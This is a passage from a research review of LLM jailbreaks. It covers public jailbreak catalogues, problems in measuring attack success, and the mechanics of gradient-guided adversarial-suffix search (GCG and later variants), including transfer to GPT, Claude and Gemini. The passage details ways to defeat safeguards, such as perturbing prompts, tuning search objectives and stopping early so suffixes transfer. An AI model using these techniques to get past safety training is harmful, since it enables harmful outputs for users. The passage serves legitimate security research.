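The team repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version gave almost the same results as the March one. On the 6 November version, the mean ASR for the large clusters fell to 0.103, and the best prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time. The baseline stayed at 0.416, so the model was no stricter about the questions themselves.

The researchers paired jailbreaks that had stopped working with harmless questions, such as what 1 plus 1 is, to see what the model was reacting to. The model refused to answer these too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that responded to the jailbreak and not to the request. This could have been a separate filter or further training on known jailbreaks, and it isn't possible to tell which from the replies alone.

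The safeguard, whatever it was, depended heavily on exact wording, so it was most effective against prompts that were already widely known. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. Translating prompts into Chinese and back raised the mean success rate from 0.103 to 0.344. Three prompts from the small clusters succeeded more than 80% of the time unchanged.

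### Votes as a record of jailbreaks

Users submitted prompts to JailbreakChat, and other users voted them up if they worked and down if they didn't. The site sorted its list by net votes, so the most popular prompts were the easiest to find.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this record from 188 archived copies of the site, dated February to December 2023. They wanted to know how quickly jailbreaks change, because a detector trained on this month's prompts may miss next year's. They removed prompts that needed several turns or had no slot for a harmful request, which left 76 prompts.

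The researchers simulated how often people used each prompt, because votes don't measure use. They assumed that half of jailbreakers are novices, who choose a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, and half are experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast those votes are rising. Suppose one prompt has 300 votes and gained one today, while another has 100 and gained nine. Novices would choose the first prompt 75% of the time and experienced users 10% of the time, so it would get 42.5% of use overall. The team drew ten prompts for each day, for a total of 3,000 samples.

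They added prompts from JailbreakHub, but only after relabelling them by hand, because they found the original labels too inaccurate for training a detector. They needed universal jailbreaks, and of 2,674 distinct prompts that JailbreakHub marked as jailbreaks, they kept about 900. Among those they discarded were 1,036 from FlowGPT, mostly long role-play stories written to produce explicit content. (The team began with 3,219 prompts, more than twice the number that Shen and colleagues report, and did not explain the difference.)

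The two teams were asking different questions, and a story that gets a model to write one forbidden scene is still a jailbreak, so the relabelling doesn't make two thirds of the catalogue worthless. The relabelling does suggest that the shift towards websites in late 2023 may be partly explained by growth on FlowGPT in sexual role-play that users tagged "jailbreak".

A detector trained on the first month of the combined data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining each week on its own predictions. But the slow change may be partly a result of the method, because most of the samples repeat the same 76 texts with different harmful requests inserted, so a detector is repeatedly tested on texts it was already trained on.

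### PrompTrend and the few-percent success rates of 2025

By 2025 the reported success rates were far lower. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from public forums between January and May 2025. Their software searched posts for 127 terms related to vulnerabilities, and a language model then rated each post's relevance. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts. They altered each one in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

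Only 2.0% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for security forums and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Gasmi and colleagues describe these differences as small, and think Discord prompts succeed most often because users there refine attacks together in real time. But psychological attacks did better in general, and they made up about half the Discord prompts, while two thirds of the GitHub prompts were technical. The type of attack alone could therefore explain the ranking.

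These figures are lower than the 68.5% that Shen's team measured on GPT-3.5, but the studies differ in too many ways to conclude that jailbreaks had nearly stopped working.

| | Shen and colleagues | JailbreakChat, in Piet and colleagues | Gasmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | 55 from the largest clusters | 76 listed on the site | 198, each altered in 71 ways |
| **Requests** | 390 questions, many answered without a jailbreak | Whatever each voter tried | Whatever the collected prompt contained |
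| **Models** | Six from 2022–23 | ChatGPT, in whatever version the voter used | Nine commercial models |
| **Judge** | A language model answering yes or no | Users' votes | Keywords, then people for unclear replies |
| **Result** | Mean ASR of 68.5% on GPT-3.5 | Net votes | Mean ASR of 2.0% |

The 71 alterations have the largest effect on the measured success rate. A prompt that worked on a model in one form and failed in the other 70 would score 1.4%, although an attacker would need only the form that worked. Shen's team scored each prompt as its author had posted it. Their question set also raised their average, because the models answered many of the questions without any jailbreak.

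The judges also defined success differently. Gasmi and colleagues sorted replies into four outcomes and classed 44.9% as "neutral", a category that includes partial compliance. A judge limited to yes or no would have counted some of those as successes. Even within their paper, the figures are hard to reconcile. A separate analysis by risk score reports success rates of 11.3% for low-risk prompts and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones, both far above the overall 2.0%. The problem is common in this field, and the benchmark *JailbreakBench* was created partly because success rates were computed "in incomparable ways".

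JailbreakChat's votes can't establish how jailbreak success changed over time, because a vote doesn't record the request, the model version or the number of attempts. The best evidence is still Shen and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 versions using the same prompts and questions. It shows that the success of a fixed set of public prompts can collapse within months, but it doesn't measure how well people could jailbreak the updated model with new prompts.

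### What the catalogues leave out

All these collections depend on people publishing a prompt and, in most cases, calling it a jailbreak, so they favour prompts that others can reuse. The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs mostly just claimed to have permission, and they would have had little reason to post their messages on FlowGPT. The collections also lean towards prompts written for ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, where users had to name the model a prompt was for, 90% of the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5.

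How often people use a jailbreak technique is a poor guide to how well it works, even when everyone faces the same task. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which participants used impersonation or fiction in 51% of their conversations with the models. A different family of techniques, which the study labels data poisoning, had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. A catalogue built from that challenge would still consist mostly of personas and stories, because participants tried those most often.

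Private groups are even harder to count. Shen's team found its Discord servers through a public directory and looked only at the largest, which excluded unlisted and small servers. Some groups, such as the "Anarchy" users, deliberately kept their prompts private, and the catalogue includes the "Anarchy" prompts only because the researchers were able to join the server. Gasmi and colleagues covered only public forums in English, and suspect that criminals or state-sponsored actors keep the most sophisticated attacks to themselves. If so, a low success rate among public prompts partly reflects where the researchers looked.

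The clusters may not group prompts by how they work. Two long prompts can share most of their text but differ in the one sentence that makes the model comply, and prompts that use the same trick can have entirely different wording. The Louvain algorithm also puts each prompt in exactly one cluster, although an "Advanced" prompt combines at least four strategies.

Sorting by hand avoids some of these problems. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), three researchers independently sorted prompts into ten patterns, allowing more than one per prompt. They grouped the patterns into three types, which were pretending, shifting the model's attention and claiming special privileges. Yu and colleagues had three researchers read the 448 prompts in their collection and derive categories from the texts, and also arrived at ten patterns. The matching totals are weaker evidence of agreement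 than they seem, because one team started from a published list of eight patterns and the other counted design principles of its own.

Human categories still describe how a prompt is written. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, found this to be true of most of the ten patterns from 2023 when it tried to fit them into a larger scheme. It had to divide "attention shifting" among several headings, including code, foreign-language text and arguments about duty. Calling a prompt a role-play doesn't establish that the role makes the model answer. Testing this requires experiments that change one part of a prompt at a time, as Yu's team did with a persona prompt, or a causal model of many features at once.

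A detector trained on a catalogue also learns only from the kinds of text people have posted. With weekly retraining, the detector built by Piet and colleagues caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in their own dataset. They then tested it on suffixes from GCG, the automatic search introduced by Zou's team. These suffixes were unlike any of the catalogued prompts, and the detector caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that had produced harmful replies. A slower system caught 79%. It ignored the wording, replaced the harmful request with ten others and checked whether the model answered those as well.

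## Automatic search for adversarial suffixes

The GCG suffixes looked unlike anything in the catalogues because a program had chosen their tokens. The program changed one token at a time and measured how each change affected the chance that the model would start a compliant reply. In mid-2023 researchers did not know whether this kind of search could defeat a safety-trained chatbot. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and both nearly always failed. The researchers suspected that the methods were too weak, not that Vicuna was secure. A month later Zou and colleagues, whose team included Carlini and Nasr, published GCG, which succeeded on Vicuna almost every time.

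### Why the early searches failed

A program that can only replace whole tokens has too many possible suffixes to try them all. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrapSuffix* that one Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which allows over 10¹⁰⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

A program can instead search among embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. It can adjust these numbers smoothly, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks easy to construct. But the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, so they usually can't be entered into public chatbots, which accept only text.

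Carlini and colleagues tested two methods that produce real tokens. ARCA replaces tokens one at a time, using gradients to decide which replacements to try. GBDA adjusts a probability for every token at every position and then draws tokens from those probabilities. They tried to make a model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens during an ordinary conversation. The attacker could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question but could not change the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

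When the tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and 61% on a version of LLaMA that could chat but also had no safety training. On Vicuna it succeeded 8% of the time. GBDA's success rates on the same three models were 16%, 10% and 1%. Moving the tokens in front of the question made the attack harder, and ARCA's success rate on LLaMA fell from 61% to 2%.

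These results could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks had missed inputs that would have worked. To find out, the researchers built problems that they knew had solutions. They took openings from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", but if the earlier text has opened a bracket just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. Whenever a rare continuation like this turned up, the researchers knew that at least one sequence could cause it. They then tested whether each attack could find such a sequence.

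ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%, respectively. Because both methods failed on most problems known to have solutions, their failures on Vicuna were little evidence that the model was safe.

The team had more success with models that accept images. By adjusting the pixels, they made all four models they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better text search would also succeed. The image results couldn't establish this, because an image gives an attacker thousands of finely adjustable numbers, and a short string of tokens might not have offered enough freedom.

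### From flipped letters to trigger words

GCG's way of choosing replacements comes from *HotFlip*, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed to fool text classifiers. It changes a few letters in a news story so that a classifier assigns the story to the wrong topic. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier label a story about Soweto "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence.

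HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character in use is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient gives a number for each entry, which says how fast the classifier's error would grow if that entry increased slightly. If g(a) is the number for the present character and g(b) the number for a possible replacement, the estimated effect of the swap is

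g(b) − g(a)

One run of the model and one gradient computation give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. Measuring the swaps exactly would take a separate run for each. The estimate is less accurate, however, because the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of a complete swap.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues took the next step towards a universal jailbreak in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). They adapted the method to search for a short sequence of tokens that would work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, instead of computing it for one text, and chose replacements that helped across the batch. One of their triggers was the word "nobody", which they placed at the start of sentences given to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model then wrongly answered "contradiction"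 in 99.43% of the cases where the sentence did follow.

Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text whatever the user wrote. They searched for it on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and it also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. This was an early case of transfer between language models, but GPT-2 had no safety training to bypass.

To find out what language models had learned in pretraining, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wrote AutoPrompt, a program that searches for the prompt that best brings out this knowledge. At each step, it picks one position in the prompt and uses the gradient to make a shortlist of replacement tokens. Unlike HotFlip, it then runs the model on every token in the shortlist and keeps the one that works best. The model RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with 85% accuracy when given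 a hand-written prompt, and with 91% accuracy when given AutoPrompt's string of unrelated words.

The techniques behind GCG therefore existed three years before anyone used them to jailbreak a chatbot. Zou and colleagues suggest that researchers had been solving a different problem. An attack on a classifier has to preserve the meaning of the text, because if the changes turn a positive review into a negative one, the classifier is right to label it negative. When Ebrahimi and colleagues enforced this by allowing only replacement words with similar meanings, they could fool a film-review classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. A jailbreak has no such restriction, because a safety-trained model is supposed to refuse the request whatever text surrounds it.

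### The GCG algorithm

GCG needs a score that tells it whether one suffix is better than another. An obvious choice would be the probability of a complete harmful answer, but that would require the attacker to write the answer first, and the model might be more likely to give a different one. GCG instead uses the probability of an affirmative opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is [harmful request]". If the target opening consists of tokens t₁ to tₕ, the loss is

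L = −log p(t₁…tₕ | prompt) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁…tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the opening and rises as the opening becomes less likely. The search looks for a suffix that makes the loss as small as possible.

Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins by complying usually continues. The target response repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. For example, a suffix asking the model to forget the question and tell a joke could make "Sure" likely but would be useless as a jailbreak.

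The search begins with an arbitrary suffix and repeats these steps:

1. The program runs the model on the request and the current suffix, and computes the gradient of the loss for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the suffix.
2. For each position, it makes a shortlist of the tokens that the gradient rates as most likely to reduce the loss.
3. It draws a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists. Each swap changes one token at one position.
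4. It runs the model on each of the resulting suffixes and computes the exact loss.
5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

This procedure is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A coordinate is a position in the suffix, and the gradient supplies the shortlists. The search is greedy because it always takes the best swap it has just tested, without considering how that swap might affect later steps. Most of the computation goes into the exact evaluations in step 4.

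To see why that step matters, suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, "oak", "fog", "jam" and "red", and the suffix has two positions. The current suffix, "jam jam", gives the model a 2% chance of producing the affirmative opening, so the loss is −log 0.02, or 3.91. Each position has three possible swaps, and the program shortlists the two with the best gradient scores.

| Position | New suffix | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Chance of the opening |
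|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | oak jam | 1.91 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 | fog jam | 2.81 | 3.22 | 4% |
| 1 | red jam | 4.31 | Not tested | |
| 2 | jam red | 3.01 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 2 | jam oak | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3% |
| 2 | jam fog | 4.61 | Not tested | |

According to the gradient estimate, putting "oak" in the first position is by far the best swap and would raise the chance of the opening to about 15%. The swap actually lowers the chance to 1%, so a program that relied on the gradient alone would end up with a worse suffix than it had before. GCG runs the model on all four shortlisted suffixes, selects "jam red" because it has the lowest loss, and computes a new gradient from there for the next step.

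### Why it helps to search every position

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 3. AutoPrompt chooses a position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements at positions throughout the suffix. If AutoPrompt had chosen the first position in the example, its best result would have been "fog jam", with a 4% chance of the opening instead of 10%.

The difference adds up over many steps. Suppose a suffix has 20 positions and only two currently have a useful replacement. If AutoPrompt chooses positions at random, it will pick one of those two in a tenth of its steps and gain nothing in the others. GCG sends about a tenth of its tests to those two positions in every step, so over time it runs the same number of tests there as AutoPrompt but has a chance to improve the suffix at each step. It also avoids spending a whole step's tests on one position, where the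 later candidates on the shortlist are usually less promising than the first few.

This reasoning makes the advantage plausible but doesn't show how large it is. Zou and colleagues measured it by comparing both programs with the same number of model evaluations per step, and described the effect of the change as surprisingly large.

### One suffix for many requests

The procedure so far finds a suffix for a single request. To find a universal one, Zou and colleagues add up the gradients and losses for several requests, each with its own affirmative opening, and look for swaps that reduce the total loss. Before adding the gradients, they scale them to the same length so that no request has an outsized influence on the shortlist. The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. They found that this worked better than using every request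 from the start.

The same sum can include several models if they split text into the same tokens. An attacker can then search for a suffix that works on many requests and many models at once.

Some suffixes found by such a search are partly readable. One contained a garbled instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" in front of it, which is roughly what the loss rewards. The search started from an arbitrary string and had no rule favouring readable text. Other suffixes had much less recognisable structure, although combining several requests and models seemed to make such structure more common.

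### AdvBench and the results on open models

To test GCG, the researchers created AdvBench, a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and insults, which average 16 tokens. An attack succeeds if the model outputs the exact string. The second contains 500 harmful behaviours, which are requests for things like malware or help with identity theft. For these, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which a person sometimes had to judge.

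The team wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand, then used random selections of them to prompt a version of Vicuna without safety training to generate the benchmark's entries. Because all the behaviours came from one model imitating a small set of examples, many are probably alike. A suffix that works on behaviours not used in the search has therefore generalised to new but similar requests, and might work less well on requests from other sources.

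The researchers compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, which adjusts embeddings and repeatedly moves them to the nearest real tokens. In the table, the exact-string and single-behaviour columns each cover 100 attempts, with a new search for every attempt. For the last two columns, the researchers searched for one suffix on 25 behaviours, then tried it on 100 others.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single behaviours | 25 behaviours used in the search | 100 unseen behaviours |
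|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt was clearest on the harder tasks. GCG made Vicuna produce 88% of the exact strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, and made Llama-2 produce 57% (given as 55% in one place in the paper's text). On Llama-2, its universal suffix worked on 84% of unseen behaviours, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. But AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG at making Vicuna comply with harmful requests, so a method from 2020 would have been enough to jailbreak Vicuna, given a suitable target and a suffix placed after the request.

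This comparison also helps interpret the failures that Carlini and colleagues reported. They had left AutoPrompt's close relatives out of their tests because ARCA had outperformed such methods in earlier work. Their task also differed from a jailbreak, which only has to get the model to answer the question. They were trying to make a polite chatbot swear in reply to an innocent question, so the attack had to introduce content that nobody had asked for.

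Surprisingly, the table shows that on Llama-2 the suffix for 25 behaviours did better than suffixes made for one behaviour each. It worked on 84% of requests that weren't used in the search, while the single-behaviour suffixes worked on 56%. This may be partly because the universal search uses more computation, since each step evaluates its candidates on up to 25 requests. A search on one request may also get stuck on a swap that helps only with that request's wording, and adding other requests may steer it towards a more general suffix.

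### Transfer to commercial models

GCG needs a model's weights, so Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on open models and then tried them on closed ones such as GPT-4. They made two suffixes using Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third using those models and two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They tested the suffixes on 388 harmful behaviours.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
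|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

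The highest figures, including 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, are for an ensemble. The researchers tried the three suffixes and the joined version one after another and counted a success if any of them worked. The paper's text gives different numbers. One passage has 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and another has "up to 84%" for both. The differences don't affect the general finding.

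The ensemble had up to four attempts at each request, while the plain request had one. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gap on the OpenAI and Claude models, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which should make a model give the same reply each time. A fairer baseline would have been four harmless rewordings of each request, because some of those might also have worked. For Google's PaLM 2, the researchers used a higher temperature and counted a success if any of eight replies complied, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

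Joining the suffixes together helped with GPT-3.5 but not with GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer input and asked what the user meant. Claude 2 resisted nearly everything. The researchers thought that this was partly due to a filter in its chat interface, which seemed to block some requests before the model processed them. (On GPT-3.5, one of them got nearly all the remaining requests answered by rewording each by hand for up to 30 seconds.)

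Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing it, and expected some of the exact strings to stop working. As with DAN, blocking a published string doesn't stop anyone from making another, and GCG can produce new ones automatically.

### Why suffixes transfer

A suffix that works better on the models used in the search doesn't necessarily work better on others. When Zou and colleagues tracked a search on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the source models was still slowly falling. The search was overfitting to the source models. The early swaps probably exploit something that many models have in common, while the later ones exploit peculiarities of the source models. An attacker who wants a suffix to transfer should therefore stop early, but can't tell from the loss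 when to stop.

Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Research on images had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies, and the researchers conjectured that the same is true of text. If so, the success rate on GPT-3.5 may have been high because the search used Vicuna, and Claude 2 may have appeared more secure only because nobody had searched for suffixes on a copy of Claude.

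If the conjecture is right, suffixes from a model trained on Claude's replies should work better on Claude, and likewise for ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs, and it had a higher average success rate across closed models than suffixes from the other sources. But an average can't show whether Claude accounted for the improvement.

Other results in the same paper fit the conjecture less well. The better Vicuna suffix worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 31.7% of those to PaLM 2, even though Vicuna was not a copy of PaLM 2. The eight replies per request may have inflated the PaLM 2 figure, but copying can't be the only cause of transfer. Zou's team mention a broader explanation from image research, that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns and so fail on the same inputs.

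In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta developed separately from ChatGPT, and tested the resulting suffixes on seven other models. The success rate was 43.3% on a later version of GPT-3.5 and 44.8% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When they ran the search on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, a Chinese model, the rates were 49.5% and 42.5%, respectively. The GPT-3.5 rates are close to those Zou's team got with Vicuna, so an attacker doesn't seem to need a model that imitates ChatGPT.

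However, the experiment combined GCG with another technique. Xiao and colleagues put the optimised text before the question and ended the message with an instruction to begin the reply in a particular way. Their main results don't include a run with this instruction and no optimised text, so it's unclear how much the instruction contributed. In 2023, a similar instruction raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 only from 1.8% to 5.7%, but that test used a different version of the model and different wording.

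The two sources in the 2026 study also make it possible to compare transfer in both directions. Text from Llama-2 worked on Yi 49.8% of the time, while text from Yi worked on Llama-2 only 6.5% of the time. If transfer depended only on how similar two models are, the rates should have been closer, because Llama-2 is exactly as similar to Yi as Yi is to Llama-2. The gap suggests that the target's own resistance matters a great deal. (The results for Yi may be provisional, as a note on the table describes its standard deviations as placeholders.)

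Safety training could account for some of that resistance. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, cite a finding by Meade and others that suffixes transfer poorly to models trained on human preferences between replies. This fits the results for Llama-2-Chat, which had such training, and Vicuna, which did not. But OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences, and the ensemble worked better on it than on the other closed models.

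This more recent work doesn't directly test the copying conjecture or the alternatives. A direct test would train one version of an open model on ChatGPT's replies and another on Claude's, search for suffixes on each version, and try both sets on ChatGPT and Claude. The evidence so far suggests that copying may help suffixes transfer but isn't necessary for transfer.

### Changing the objective

GCG's loss weights every token in the affirmative opening equally, which later researchers found slows the search. Liu and colleagues tracked the loss for individual tokens and found that the first one was the bottleneck. This makes sense because a model that has already produced "Sure" is likely to continue with "here is". Since the program adds up the losses for all the tokens, it can choose a swap that makes the later ones slightly more likely over one that makes progress on the first.

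They therefore split the search into two stages. The program first looks for a suffix that makes the opening word likely whatever the request, then continues from that suffix with the full target. Because the second stage takes the request into account again, this order also addresses the worry that the model might write "Sure" and then change the subject. With the same total number of steps, the success rate on Llama-2 rose from 19.5% to 39.0% on the test requests from HarmBench, a later benchmark of harmful requests with its own trained judge.

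The suffixes from the first stage could also be useful starting points for a search on another model. The second stage reached 28.9% on Llama-2 when it started with a suffix from the Mistral model. A suffix may therefore help attack a different model even if it doesn't work there unchanged.

Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, let the program decide which tokens to concentrate on. If Lᵢ is the loss for token i in the target reply, its weight is

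wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/α)

where a smaller α puts more weight on the tokens with the highest losses. Suppose that the target has two tokens, with losses of 4 and 1, and that α is 1. The weights are then about 0.95 and 0.05, so nearly all the pressure falls on the token that the model is least willing to produce. On Llama-2 these tended to be words that set the format of a reply, such as "Sure" and "Step", and not words about the harmful topic.

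They also added a penalty for the word "I", which appears in almost every refusal. With both changes, the success rate on Llama-2 was 99.5%, compared with 66.0% for GCG, and the average search needed 41 forward passes by their count instead of 534. They also used a different method to write the target replies, which may have contributed to the improvement.

Because the new objective focuses on format, a suffix found for one question often worked on others. The best suffix worked on 96% of the other questions. It made the model format its answers like a mathematical theorem with numbered steps, whatever the question was about. Wang and Qi also report that their suffixes transferred to other models better than GCG's. If so, some of GCG's overfitting may come from optimizing for the exact wording of a target that includes the request.

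A different weakness appears when the program searches on many requests at once. Xiao and colleagues point out that the loss for a request doesn't drop to zero when the jailbreak starts to work on it. The search can still lower the average loss by making the target opening more likely on requests the model already answers, so easy requests keep taking up effort that the hard ones need. To counter this, the researchers also scored each suffix by its average loss on the half of the requests where it did worst.

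### Changing the search

The greedy rule also has a drawback, because GCG keeps only one suffix at each step and one of those it discards might have led to a better result later. Xiao and colleagues replaced the single long run with several short ones and continued only from the suffixes with the best combined scores, keeping the total number of steps the same.

The success rate on Llama-2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and the average on the seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. Search time fell from 471 minutes to 195. Zou's team had found that long runs overfit, which could explain why the suffixes from short runs transferred better. But the success rate also rose on the source model, where overfitting does no harm, so the long greedy run must have been missing better suffixes there too.

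These gains are hard to compare across studies because the results for ordinary GCG differ so much. All figures below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Study | Requests | Suffix | ASR of GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | AdvBench | One for each request | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues | AdvBench, unseen | One for all | 84% |
| Wang and Qi | AdvBench | One for each request | 66.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | HarmBench, unseen | One for all | 19.5% |
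| Xiao and colleagues | HarmBench | One for all, with an added instruction | 43.7% |

The drop from 84% to 19.5% for a shared suffix on unseen requests is larger than most of the improvements reported in the later papers. HarmBench uses different requests and judges responses with a trained classifier, whereas Zou's team relied partly on human judgement. Either difference could explain the drop. Comparisons between a new method and GCG are therefore more informative when both figures come from the same study.

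The search also relies on the loss to predict whether a jailbreak will work, and a defender can try to make that prediction unreliable. Du and colleagues retrained models so that suffixes containing certain decoy tokens have a lower loss than similar suffixes without them but still don't produce harmful answers. A program that minimises the loss tends to settle on these decoys and stop improving. Any working suffix it does find should contain decoy tokens that reveal the attack. The team reports that this reduced the average success rate of suffix attacks to below 0.01%, and that the defence remained effective when the attacker knew about the decoys. Defences against adversarial images often looked just as strong until other researchers designed attacks specifically for them, so independent tests will matter here.

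### GCG on newer models

In 2023, newer models seemed more resistant. The suffixes worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and much less often on Claude 2 than on Claude 1. Zou and colleagues warned against concluding that safety training was solving the problem, because the suffixes in this comparison came from searches that included Vicuna, the partial copy of GPT-3.5.

In the 2026 results, success rates don't rise or fall steadily with the age of the target model. When Xiao and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2, the suffixes it produced worked on 44.8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released in 2025, but on only 5.8% of requests to Gemma-7B, a smaller and older Google model. Their improved search raised the rate on Gemma to just 7.2%, although combining it with a variant of GCG raised it to 26.8%.

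These are fairly weak tests of current systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and most of the others in the study are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. None of the later studies discussed here tried GCG on the largest commercial models of 2026, which developers can also protect with filters. The continued success on Gemini shows that suffix attacks still work on models newer than those they were invented for. But a low success rate for suffixes found using Llama-2 would not show that a model is secure, because an attacker could search directly on the model if its weights were available, or otherwise start from a better source model.

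## Methods that combine human and machine search

DAN is clearly manual and GCG is clearly automatic, but many other methods divide the work between people and programs in ways these two labels don't describe. Methods can be compared more precisely by who proposes the candidate prompts, who scores them, what access to the model the search needs, and whether a person can read the result. For DAN, a person proposes and scores the candidates, the search needs only the model's replies, and the result is readable. For GCG, a program proposes and scores the candidates, the search needs the model's weights, and the result is mostly unreadable.

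### Handwritten text with a machine-made suffix

Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, also tried one of the simplest combinations of human and machine search. When their suffixes failed on about 50 requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each prompt. Nearly all of the prompts then worked, and the rewording took less than half an hour in total.

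A person could therefore quickly complete an attack that the program had started, but how much each contributed is unclear because the researchers did not report sending the reworded requests without a suffix. In the user study by Yu's team, novices' small changes to a plain request all failed on GPT-3.5. This suggests that the suffix still mattered, although the study used a different request.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) first wrote a template by hand. It contained a slot for the request and rules about how the reply should begin and what it should avoid. A program then searched for a suffix to add at the end. It changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if "Sure" became more likely as the first word of the reply.

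This random search needs only the log-probability of "Sure" (the logarithm of the probability the model gives that word), not gradients. OpenAI's developer interface listed log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. On harder requests, the program could start from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, a technique called self-transfer.

The tests covered 50 harmful requests, and a reply counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored it 10 out of 10. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table.

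| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | Not reported | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The handwritten template alone was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 but scored 0% on the Llama models. It may still have given the search on those models a better starting point, by making "Sure" more likely without making it the most likely word. The main results don't include a search without the template, so they don't show whether it did.

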